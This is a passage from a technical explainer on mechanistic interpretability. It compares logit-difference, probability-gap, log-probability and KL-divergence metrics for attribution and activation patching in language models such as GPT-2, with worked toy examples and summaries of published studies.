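When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the attention heads in the same task by the unembedding, they found that the heads raised the logit of the start year itself the most. In the example, the heads would raise the logit of "32", which is a wrong answer because the end year has to be greater. Direct attribution would count this against the heads, even though the later MLP layers need the start year to work out which numbers are larger. Only the attention heads can bring it to the last position.

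### When later components compensate

When a researcher disables a component, later components can also compensate for it and hide its direct effect, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), studying how models recall facts in *The Hydra Effect*, found that disabling one whole attention layer caused another to compensate. Each disabled layer affected only a few later ones. The models compensated even though they were trained without dropout, a technique that could have explained the effect because it encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

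Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes and found self-repair across the full training distribution, not just on selected tasks. Later components usually restored only part of the lost direct effect. The amount restored varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss, so no single correction factor can convert a direct effect into a total one.

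One of the mechanisms they identified is the final normalisation. Disabling a head can shorten the stream, which lowers r and enlarges the contribution of every remaining component. In the two-entry example, the attention head has a credit of 2.0, and the embedding and the MLP layer have 0.6 between them. Without the head, r falls from 5 to 3 and that 0.6 becomes 1.0. The logit difference therefore falls by 1.6 instead of 2.0, so the lower r offsets a fifth of the loss even though no other component changes its output.

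In their second mechanism, Anti-Erasure, a small number of neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier head wrote. With the head gone, they have less to cancel, so the answer's logit falls by less than the contribution attributed to the head. Rushing and Nanda also discuss, more speculatively, why a model would repair itself. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves on the current prediction, so it would correct damage from a missing head in the same way as any other error in the residual stream.

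Because of self-repair, a head can have a large direct effect and a small total effect. The direct effect is more useful for explaining a particular answer, but researchers need the total effect if they want to change the model's behaviour by removing a component.

### Checking attribution against interventions

Two studies have compared attribution with intervention, and they seem to disagree. Hanna and colleagues had read components' outputs through the unembedding without applying the final normalisation. This concerned them, so in an appendix they repeated the analysis by intervention for the most important neurons in MLP 10. They replaced each neuron's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution for a start year ending in 01, let the normalisation run as usual, and recorded the change in every year's logit.

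Each neuron raised and lowered essentially the same years under both methods, and only the magnitudes differed. Replacing the ten most important neurons together also gave the same result as adding up their separate effects. If the neurons had changed r substantially, the joint effect would probably have differed from the sum. These results are good evidence that normalisation did not distort the attribution here, at least for single neurons, each of which supplies a small part of the stream. They are not evidence about total effects, because both methods measure only the direct route.

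van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They studied a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of numerical data, and looked for the components that make it write a particular operator such as sine. They report that direct logit attribution mainly picks up correlations and is a poor way to find these components.

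But van Breda and Acar use the name for a different procedure. They replaced one component's activation with its average over 1,000 equations, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in the operator's logit. Later components could respond to the replacement, so the measured change is a total effect. The components they replaced were in the model's encoder, which processes the numerical data and passes the result to a separate decoder that writes the formula. Encoder components add nothing directly to the stream from which the model computes its logits, so they have no direct effect for attribution to measure.

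They tested whether the components with the largest individual effects make up a working circuit, a subset that can produce the operator without normal input from the rest. They started with every encoder component replaced by its average and restored them one at a time, beginning with the one whose replacement had changed the logit most. For sine, restoring the first 50 components did not improve the score, and the model needed almost all the encoder components to reach the required performance.

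Even a perfect ranking might have produced a nearly flat score over most of the first 50 components, because the smallest sine circuit the researchers found had 52 components, all necessary by their criteria. The ranking's need for nearly the whole encoder is a more serious failure than the flat score, and self-repair is one possible cause. If two components can compensate for each other, replacing either one alone changes little, so both rank near the bottom even though the circuit needs at least one of them.

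## What the softmax does to a probability gap

The final normalisation usually has a modest effect on how a logit difference divides among components, but the softmax has a much larger effect on how a probability gap divides. A component that adds equally to both answers' logits can receive a large attribution, and even the sign of that attribution can depend on the order in which the researcher adds the components.

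### The link between the two metrics

Suppose both metrics compare the same two tokens, and let S be their combined probability, P(correct) + P(comparison). The logit difference Δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so P(correct) equals P(comparison) × e^Δ. Put this into the gap G and into S, divide one by the other, and P(comparison) cancels:

```
G / S = (e^Δ − 1) / (e^Δ + 1) = tanh(Δ / 2)

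G = S × tanh(Δ / 2)
```

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is 0 at 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. tanh(Δ / 2) is the gap the model would have if the two tokens were its only options, so it depends only on the model's preference between them. S is the total probability the model gives the two tokens. In the finished toy model, Δ is −2 and S is 0.99, so the gap is 0.99 × tanh(−1), or −0.76.

Either factor can make the gap small, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which one did. A gap of 0.03 could come from probabilities of 0.50 and 0.47, where the model nearly always gives one of the two answers and the two are about equally likely. It could also come from 0.031 and 0.001, where the correct answer is 31 times as likely as the other but the model nearly always gives neither. Reporting Δ or S with the gap distinguishes these cases.

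The identity also holds for sets of tokens, such as the later and earlier years in Hanna and colleagues' greater-than task, if Δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' summed probabilities. This Δ does not divide among components the way a difference between two logits does. The identity fails if Δ uses the mean logit of several wrong answers, so the two metrics can then have opposite signs.

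### Credit that depends on order

A researcher could divide the toy model's probability gap among its components by adding them one at a time and crediting each with the change it makes. The table shows the results for two orders.

| | Δ | S | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | |
| **Order A, B, C** | | | | |
| Add A | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| Add B | 1 | 0.96 | 0.45 | +0.42 |
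| Add C | −2 | 0.99 | −0.76 | −1.20 |
| **Order A, C, B** | | | | |
| Add A | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| Add C | −2 | 0.29 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| Add B | −2 | 0.99 | −0.76 | −0.53 |

B adds 6 to both answers' logits, which leaves Δ unchanged but raises S, and so multiplies the existing probability gap. If B comes second, the right answer is slightly ahead, and B multiplies the gap by about 15, from 0.03 to 0.45. If B comes last, the wrong answer is ahead, and B makes the gap about 3.4 times as negative. B's credit therefore changes sign between the two orders, even though B does the same thing in both. C's credit varies almost fivefold. Measured by logit difference, the credits are +1, 0 and −3 in any order.

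The order of the model's layers does not settle this, because the model applies the softmax only once, after every component has written to the stream. It therefore never computes the intermediate gap of 0.45. Attention heads in the same layer also have no order.

### Saturation

The derivative of the softmax shows how far a small change in a logit moves a probability:

```
∂P(t) / ∂logit(t) = P(t) × (1 − P(t))
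∂P(t) / ∂logit(s) = −P(t) × P(s),     for any other token s
```

A token's probability is most sensitive to its own logit at 0.5, where the derivative is 0.25. At 0.01 and at 0.99 it is about 0.01, or 25 times smaller. This flattening at both ends is called saturation. For a larger change c in one token's logit, with the other logits fixed, the new probability is P × e^c / (1 − P + P × e^c). Adding 2 to the logit therefore has very different effects:

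| Probability before | Probability after | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

The gap also saturates as the logit difference Δ grows. With the two answers' total probability S fixed, the gap's derivative with respect to Δ is S × (1 − tanh²(Δ / 2)) / 2, which is about 14 times smaller at Δ = 4 than at Δ = 0. So a component that adds a fixed amount to Δ looks much more important when the answers are close than when one already has a large lead.

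Saturation near zero hides components that work against an answer. A component can push an answer's logit well below average, but the answer's probability after the softmax is close to 0 either way. Wiegreffe and colleagues give this as a reason to look at logits. For example, lowering a wrong answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes a drop of about 2.3 in its logit, but the probability changes by less than 0.001.

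A token's log-probability also changes little when its probability is near 1, even if its logit rises a lot. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calculates that raising a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes an extra 9.22 on its logit, but increases its probability by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by only 0.01. The paper therefore uses the log-odds of the answer against everything else, log [P / (1 − P)], and proves that adding c to a token's logit changes its log-odds by exactly c.

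The log-odds of a token against all others is an attractive compromise because it covers the whole vocabulary without saturating. But it is not fully additive, because a component usually changes the other tokens' logits too. In the toy model, B raises the log-odds of "2" by 3.9 in the order A, B, C and by 1.3 in the order A, C, B. B's credit can't be negative here, because B raises the logit of "2" at least as much as any other token's.

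*Forbidden Facts* also tested additivity in Llama-2 chat models. The researchers took components' direct contributions from prompts that forbade the correct answer and put them into matching prompts that forbade a different word. The effects of replacing components one at a time summed to roughly the effect of replacing them together when there were few components, but to less than that when there were many. Both the final normalisation and changes in other tokens' logits could contribute to the shortfall.

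The same flattening affects methods that trace a prediction to training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − P as the model becomes confident, while the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits does not vanish.

### Averaging over orders

One remedy for order-dependence is to add the components in every possible order and average each one's credit. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Three components have six orders:

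| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.03 | +0.42 | −1.20 |
| A, C, B | +0.03 | −0.53 | −0.25 |
| B, A, C | +0.45 | 0 | −1.20 |
| B, C, A | +0.11 | 0 | −0.86 |
| C, A, B | −0.18 | −0.53 | −0.04 |
| C, B, A | +0.11 | −0.82 | −0.04 |
| Average | +0.09 | −0.24 | −0.60 |

The averages sum to the final gap, apart from rounding, and no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of order. But B still gets a credit of −0.24, nearly three times as large as A's, although B favours neither answer. This credit correctly describes B's average effect on the gap across all orders, but it does not measure preference, because the gap depends on both preference and S. A's credit is negative in one order for the same reason. When C is already in place, the wrong answer leads, and A raises S enough to widen that lead even though it shifts preference towards the right answer.

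The other difficulty is that an exact calculation needs the gap for every subset of components, and N components have 2^N subsets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses an exact calculation to divide an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values, the three inputs to the attention calculation. Three components have only eight subsets, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43, which is too many to compute.

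Researchers therefore sample orders at random. Sampling L orders reduces the number of evaluations to L × (N + 1), according to *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the method to robot control. In simulated tests where the exact values were known, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03. Sampling 128 orders of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 18,560 evaluations, though that many heads may well need more orders than the smaller number of blocks in those tests.

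The computation needed to evaluate subsets of components depends on whether the researcher is measuring direct or total effects. For direct effects, the researcher can save each component's output once, add up different subsets, and repeat only the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax. For total effects, the researcher has to run the model again for every subset, and later components may compensate for the missing ones.

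Other shortcuts change what the average measures. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) stops following an order once fewer than half the heads remain. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) removes at most four layers, on the grounds that a model missing many layers is reduced to guessing. According to the paper, this overestimates the values because it leaves out many near-zero contributions, but the ranking stays accurate. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses an approximation based on pairs of heads for TinyLlama's 704 heads.

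### Following a path

A researcher can also increase all the components together instead of adding them one at a time. The researcher multiplies every component's contribution by a number t and raises t from 0 to 1 in many small, equal steps. At each step, they multiply the gap's gradient by each component's original contribution. A component's credit is the average of its products over all the steps. This method is called integrated gradients, and researchers more often apply it to a model's inputs.

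The gradient at the end point alone can understate a feature's effect if the output has levelled off by then. Summing gradients along a path avoids this because the path also covers the region where the output was rising. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the output rises by 0.993 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, but its gradient at 1 is only 0.034.

For the toy model, the straight path gives credits of about +0.05 to A, −0.26 to B and −0.54 to C. Like the averages over orders, these sum to the final gap, apart from rounding. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) shows that the credits from every path method sum to the total, and that averaging over orders is equivalent to averaging over paths that add one component at a time. Different paths can still divide the same total differently. The straight path gives A a little more than half the credit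 it gets from averaging over orders, and no property of the model determines which division is correct.

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) proves that the path does not matter when the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. Unlike the probability gap, the logit difference has this form if r, the scale in the final normalisation, is held fixed, so every path gives the same credits for it.

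Path methods also need a starting point and enough steps. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an early paper on these methods, examined an image classifier's highest softmax output along the path from a baseline to each of thirty images. For most of the images, the output levelled off about a fifth of the way along. Evenly spaced steps on such a path would fall mostly in the flat part and could miss detail where the probability changes.

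More steps do not always reduce the mismatch between the credits and the actual change in the logit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Giang Nguyen, 2026) applied integrated gradients to the input tokens of OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks. With 200 steps, the median mismatch was still 47%. Much of this came from abrupt switches between experts along the path, and holding the choice of experts fixed reduced the mismatch to 17%. A path that scales only the direct contributions to the final stream avoids this problem because the model's final operations are smooth.

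Nguyen also measured how much the choice of output matters by attributing the logit, log-probability and probability of the same token to the words of 120 prompts and comparing the word rankings. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The last figure is surprising because a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. At any one point, the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P, so both would rank the inputs identically. Along a path, however, P changes, and the probability version gives more weight to stretches where P is high. Numerical error may also explain some of the disagreement, given the mismatches on this model. He tested single tokens and inputs rather than probability gaps and components, but the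 same reweighting would occur with components.

*IG-Lens* (Duc Anh Nguyen, 2026) uses another path, which follows the residual stream from layer to layer. It applies the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax to the stream at selected layers, and credits each with the change in the answer's probability since the previous selected layer. These changes sum exactly to the total change, with the normalisation included, as in Trędowicz and colleagues' path average, but the default method computes them by subtraction alone.

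The method is still order-dependent, because it fixes the order instead of averaging over different orders. Applied to the toy model's gap, it would return +0.03, +0.42 and −1.20. The credits also depend on which layers the researcher selects. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered a question about the capital of Vietnam, layer 12 received 0.96 of the probability of the word "capital", but it was the lowest layer selected, so its share included everything earlier layers had done. Nguyen also notes that the method omits what a layer contributes through later layers. He proposes disabling the layers with the largest credits to see whether this lowers the probability most, but does not report any results.

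*TPA* (2025) divides a layer's change in probability among its heads in proportion to the exponential of each head's contribution to the answer's logit. Shares proportional to the contributions themselves would become unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. But exponentials are always positive, so every head's credit has the same sign as the layer's total. If two heads add 2 and −1 to the answer's logit and its probability rises, the head that lowered the logit still gets about 5% of the credit for the rise.

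### The case for a normalised scale

Wiegreffe and colleagues, who studied how models answer multiple-choice questions, give three reasons to use probabilities despite these problems.

They argue that probabilities show how an answer compares with the whole vocabulary, and so whether the model is likely to write it. This is an advantage over a logit difference. The advantage is smaller for finding an answer's rank, since the logits give the same ranking, and Wiegreffe and colleagues plot the highest-scoring other token on both scales. A probability also shows the answer's share of the total. The probability gap preserves only part of this information, because it combines S with the preference between the two answers.

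Probabilities are also convenient when a question has many correct answers. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same summed gap as Hanna and colleagues for a greater-than task, where the logit difference can only be approximated by comparing two individual years. The summed gap measures success on the task directly, but it does not show how to divide that success among components.

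Wiegreffe and colleagues also argue that different models often have logits of different sizes, whereas probabilities always run from 0 to 1. This argument is sound for comparing outputs. A probability of 0.8 means that a model sampling at temperature 1 would write the token 80% of the time, whatever the size of its logits.

Components that supply the same share of the logit difference in two models can have very different effects on the probability gap. Suppose two models can choose only between two answers and have logit differences of 4 and 8, and one component in each supplies half of the difference. Removing that component lowers the probability gap from 0.96 to 0.76 in the first model and from 0.999 to 0.96 in the second, so its effect is nearly six times as large in the first. To compare shares, a researcher could divide each component's logit credit by the model's total logit difference,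 as long as the total is not close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that the probability gap, because it is bounded, is easier to compare than the logit difference across prompts that differ in "total log-probability mass". They presumably mean the share of probability that goes to the two answers, since probabilities over the whole vocabulary always sum to 1. If so, the identity implies that the gap makes the model's preferences between the answers harder to compare. When two prompts have the same logit difference but combined answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is nine times as large on the first. This scaling is useful for giving less weight to prompts on which the model rarely gives either answer.

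Wiegreffe and colleagues also argue that probabilities separate changes specific to the answer tokens from changes to the whole vocabulary. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how general changes can mislead in image classifiers, where adding the same amount to every logit can change an explanation based on logits without changing the prediction or an explanation based on probabilities.

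This is a good reason to prefer a probability to a single raw logit, but not to a logit difference, which cancels such changes too. The logit difference is also unaffected by a component that raises only the two answers' logits, and by the same amount, as B does. Such a component can still change both answers' probabilities and the gap between them. B's effect on probability is relevant to why the model gives one of these answers instead of some third word, but not to why it chose "1" over "2".

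## Both metrics in activation patching

Activation patching compares runs of a model on two prompts, so it can measure a component's total effect, including its effects through later layers. It works with either metric, but the same patch can look minor on one and decisive on the other.

The two prompts differ only in the detail under study, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model three times:

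1. The clean run uses the first prompt. The model favours "Paris", and the researcher saves the output of every component of interest.
2. The corrupted run uses the second prompt. The model now favours "Rome".
3. The patched run uses the second prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the saved output from the clean run. Later components then compute their own outputs from the altered stream.

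If patching a component restores "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. A patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. The correct answer to both prompts is a location, so this experiment would miss a component that makes the model predict a place name.

The restoration score is the share of the difference between the first two runs that the patch recovers:

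```
restoration = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))
```

M can be any metric. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the metric, and 1 means it restored the clean value. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models that take images and text read bar charts, leaves such values unclipped. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, also reports negative scores for groups of components, because a negative score shows that an intervention pushed the metric below its corrupted value.

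Scores become unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar results. If M is 0.5 in the clean run and 0.4 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises the corrupted run's M by 0.5 scores 0.5/0.1 = 5. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) discards prompt pairs with small denominators, which in one test removed 27 of 256. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) measures the logit difference between an opening citation bracket and a full stop, and keeps only examples where the two runs clearly favour opposite tokens. This makes the denominators large, but the results apply only to prompts where the model had a clear preference.

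### Patching in each direction

Copying clean outputs into a corrupted run is called denoising. The reverse, called noising, is copying corrupted outputs into a clean run to see which ones break the behaviour. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that denoising and noising can give different results. In the first, component C supports the answer only if both A and B are working. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the answer. In the second, either one is enough, so denoising A or B restores the answer and noising only one changes nothing. Backup heads that take over from a disabled head produce this second case in real models.

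A late component's saved output already reflects what earlier components did in the clean run, so restoring it can restore their contribution too. A high denoising score for the late component therefore does not mean that the earlier ones are unimportant.

### How the metric reshapes the score

Suppose a model can choose only between two tokens, and the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The restoration score of a patch then depends on the metric as follows:

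| Logit difference after the patch | Score by logit difference | Score by probability gap |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| +4 | 1 | 1 |

The correct token's probability, P, gives the same scores as the probability gap here, because with only two options the gap is 2P − 1 and the constants cancel in the ratio.

Suppose four components each account for 2 of the 8 units between the runs. In logits, denoising any one of them restores 0.25 of the gap, and the four scores add up to 1. In probability, each restores about 0.10, and the scores add up to 0.42. Noising is similar, since corrupting any one of the four in the clean run loses only 0.10 of the probability gap. Measured by probability, none of the components looks very important in either direction, although together they account for the whole difference.

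Patching several components together has the opposite effect. Restoring two of the four recovers half the gap, more than twice the sum of their separate scores. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found a similar excess in GPT-2 XL. When they patched windows of 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLP layers and measured probability, the peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The softmax may have contributed to this, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the excess was typically at least 20% across the metrics they tried, including logit difference.

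### Recalling facts in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda ran the best-known comparison of probability and logit difference. Their probability metric was usually the correct token's probability, not the difference between two tokens' probabilities.

One experiment tested a hypothesis from Meng and colleagues (2022), who had proposed that models recall a fact mainly in the middle MLP layers, while processing the last token of its subject. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts whose subjects had different answers. On these prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49% and a logit difference of 6.85 over the other prompt's answer. They patched five adjacent MLP layers at a time, at every token position, and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens:

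| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to its embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters far more than the middle ones when measured by probability, as the hypothesis predicts. When measured by logit difference, it matters only slightly more than the middle ones if another subject replaces the original, and less than them under noise.

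The curve of the softmax is a plausible explanation. In the two-token example, a patch that raises the logit difference from −4 to −2 has twice the effect of one that raises it from −4 to −3, but 3.4 times the effect when measured in probability. If patches at the last token were somewhat stronger than those at the middle tokens, probability would exaggerate their advantage. Zhang and Nanda did not test this explanation. The two ratios also measure different things, since the logit difference shows how far the patches shifted the logits of the two answers relative to each other, while the probability shows how much more often the model would write the correct one.

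### The floor under a negative head

Their other main experiment used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which made "John" the right answer. They patched each attention head in turn over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

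The logit difference detected both negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the correct name. Probability missed head 11.10. In the corrupted run, the correct name from the original prompt had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The heads' effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the cutoff, two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027. Patching head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, almost three quarters of its value, but did not reach the cutoff.

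This floor effect depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name instead of replacing it, the correct name kept a probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both heads. When they replaced every name with an unrelated one, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005. The probability metric then missed both heads, but the logit difference could still detect them.

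A probability gap would have had more room to fall in the original experiment. "John" is the right answer to the corrupted prompt, and GPT-2 small gives the right answer on such prompts a probability of about 0.48. The gap therefore starts at about 0.03 − 0.48 = −0.45, well above its minimum of −1. Suppose a patch lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and raises that of "John" by 1. Patching a negative head could plausibly do this, since it replaces an output written against "John" with one written against "Mary". The results are:

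| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P("Mary") | 0.03 | 0.006 | −0.024 |
| P("John") | 0.48 | 0.72 | +0.24 |
| Gap | −0.45 | −0.72 | −0.27 |

The probability gap falls about eleven times as far as the probability of "Mary". Almost all of the extra fall comes from "John". If the patch lowered the logit of "Mary" and left the logit of "John" unchanged, the gap would fall by only 0.028.

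The gap has no such advantage if the two names are the only options. A probability of 0.03 for "Mary" then means 0.97 for "John", so the gap is already close to −1. The gap would also do poorly when every name in the prompt is unrelated to the original ones, because both original names would presumably have almost no probability. Their gap would start near zero, and lowering either name's probability further would hardly change it.

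It is therefore uncertain whether the probability gap would have detected head 11.10. Other heads would also have larger effects on this scale, which would increase the standard deviation and move the cutoff.

In four experiments where Zhang and Nanda replaced words instead of adding noise, probability found only some of the heads that the logit difference found:

| Task | Found by logit difference | Missed by probability |
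|---|---|---|
| Names, second mention of the subject replaced | 7 | 11.10 |
| Names, first mention of the subject and the indirect object replaced | 5 | 9.6, 10.0, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Greater-than | 5 | 6.9, 10.4 |
| Completing Python documentation in a four-layer model | 7 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 2.3, 3.5 |

In the name task, the extra heads in the longer list are unlikely to be false alarms, because every head in these lists belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already mapped. The logit difference also missed two of the three name movers when the researchers replaced the second mention of the subject.

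Dividing by a small probability inflates effects, which is the opposite of the problem caused by the floor. In their work on arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues (2023) used a metric that divides the rise in the correct answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. A rise from 0.001 to 0.101 then counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the metric on GPT-J and found extremely sharp peaks, which they attributed mainly to the tiny denominators.

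### When damage looks like restoration

The logit difference also has a flaw. In the corrupted run, the model usually strongly prefers the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that damages the model and makes its predictions more uniform will weaken this preference and so raise the logit difference.

In the two-token example, a patch that makes the two logits equal raises the logit difference from −4 to 0 and scores 0.50, even if it carries no information about the right answer. The final normalisation can produce a smaller effect of the same kind. Suppose a patch adds a vector that contributes nothing to any logit but doubles the length of the residual stream. The normalisation then halves every logit, apart from any fixed bias, so the logit difference rises from −4 to −2 and the patch scores 0.25.

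The probability gap has the same problem. If a patch damages the model so badly that every token in a large vocabulary becomes equally likely, the gap between the two answers is 0, halfway between its clean and corrupted values, so the score is again 0.50. The correct token's probability falls from about 0.02 to almost nothing, so its score is slightly negative. Heimersheim and Nanda list probability as free of this kind of false positive, which is true of the correct token's probability but not of the probability gap.

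Checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately would expose severe damage, because the correct answer would also lose probability. Milder damage is harder to recognise, because flattening the predictions takes probability from the leading token and can give some of it to the correct one. A control patch can help detect it. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* compares its patches with random vectors of the same length. If a random vector restored as much as the real activation, the apparent restoration would probably come from damage.

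Raising the score by weakening a wrong answer is sometimes legitimate. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options. The stated reason is that some components support the correct answer by lowering the other options' logits. The logit difference also detects such components, but the score alone isn't enough to distinguish their effects from damage.

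### Why the greater-than study used a gap

A logit difference between two tokens does not fit every task. Hanna and colleagues studied greater-than prompts, which call for a two-digit end year and have dozens of correct continuations, so they subtracted the total probability of all the other years from that of the years later than the start year.

They wanted a continuous number that would respond to small shifts between the model's normal and corrupted behaviour. They also valued the gap's sensitivity to answers outside the task. If the model starts to write something other than a year, the correct years usually lose probability and the gap falls, but the difference between the logits of two chosen years might not change.

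A model that always wrote "99" would have a nearly perfect summed gap without using the start year. So they also measured "cutoff sharpness", the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. This probability gap between two individual tokens averaged 6.0%.

The two metrics gave slightly different results for the circuit that the researchers found. To test it, they gave every component outside the circuit information from prompts whose start year ended in 01. The summed gap fell from 81.7% to 72.7%, but cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%. The circuit alone therefore favoured later years slightly less overall, but distinguished more sharply between years just before and just after the start year. When they corrupted the circuit instead and left the rest of the model intact, the summed gap fell to −36.6%.

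Saturation was probably a minor problem in this range. If all the probability is on two-digit years, probability gaps of 81.7% and −36.6% correspond to log-odds of about 2.3 and −0.8. A patch that restored half of the difference in log-odds would restore about 62% of the difference in probability gap. The distortion is smaller than in the two-token example because the corrupted components still favour many of the correct years, so the gap never gets close to −100%.

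Zhang and Nanda tried a logit version of the metric, the summed logits of the later years minus the summed logits of the earlier ones. This version loses one of the main advantages of a logit difference, which is that adding a constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. For a start year of 45, there are 54 later years and 45 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit raises the metric by 9 without changing any prediction. Using means instead of sums would avoid this.

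### Log-probability and KL divergence

The correct token's log-probability has no lower bound, so it can reveal components that make an already unlikely answer even less likely. If the token has a probability of 0.03, lowering its logit by 1 reduces its log-probability by 0.98. The metric's weakness is that it levels off once the correct token is much more likely than the alternatives.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole distribution with the one from the clean run:

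```
KL = Σ P(t, clean) × log [ P(t, clean) / P(t) ],  summed over every token t
```

It is zero when the distributions match and grows as they separate. A patch's restoration score is the share of the corrupted run's divergence that it removes. In the two-token example, log-probability and KL divergence give similar scores, and both assign most of the credit early:

| Logit difference after the patch | Score by log-probability | Score by KL divergence |
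|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| +2 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The logit difference and KL scores differ when a patch makes the model more confident than it was in the clean run. If the logit difference rises to 6, its restoration score is 1.25, while the KL score is just below 1 because the model has moved past its clean distribution. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an advantage of KL divergence for testing a whole circuit. Measured by logit difference, a circuit without the components that hurt performance can look complete, or better than complete, even when half the helpful components are missing too. KL divergence penalises a departure from the clean distribution in either direction. It also counts changes to tokens unrelated to the task.

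Zhang and Nanda found that KL divergence detected both negative heads in their name task when they replaced the second mention of the subject, but neither when they replaced the first mention and the indirect object. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several metrics for every patch, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

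### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, or for every connection between components if the researcher wants to trace routes through the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs:

```
estimated effect = (gradient of M with respect to the activation) · (clean activation − corrupted activation)
```

The estimate treats the metric as a straight line through one point. This is a poor approximation for a probability close to 0 or 1, where the softmax is almost flat. At a logit difference of −4 in the two-token example, the slope of the correct token's probability is 0.018 per unit. For a patch that raises the logit difference by 2, the estimated increase in probability is 0.035, about a third of the true 0.10. For a patch that restores all 8 units, the estimate is 0.14 instead of 0.96. For the probability gap, the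 slope and both the estimated and true changes are twice as large, so the relative error is the same.

On a single two-token prompt, this shrinks every component's estimate by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Averaging over prompts, however, weights them unequally. A prompt with a corrupted logit difference of −1 has a slope of 0.20, so it counts about eleven times as much as one at −4. The averages then mostly reflect prompts on which the corrupted run doesn't strongly favour either token.

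The output softmax adds no error to a linear estimate of the patching effect when the metric is the logit difference, because the logit difference is computed before that softmax. The estimate can still be wrong because attention, the MLP layers and normalisation are also nonlinear.

Averaging the gradient along a path between the corrupted and clean runs reduces both errors. In the two-token example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps gives an estimate of 0.97 for the full change, compared with the true value of 0.96. Taking the slope only at the two ends would not help, because the probability is equally flat at both. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compare several estimators, including one that uses only the two ends, and the choice of metric could matter a great deal for that estimator.

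### What the circuit benchmarks use

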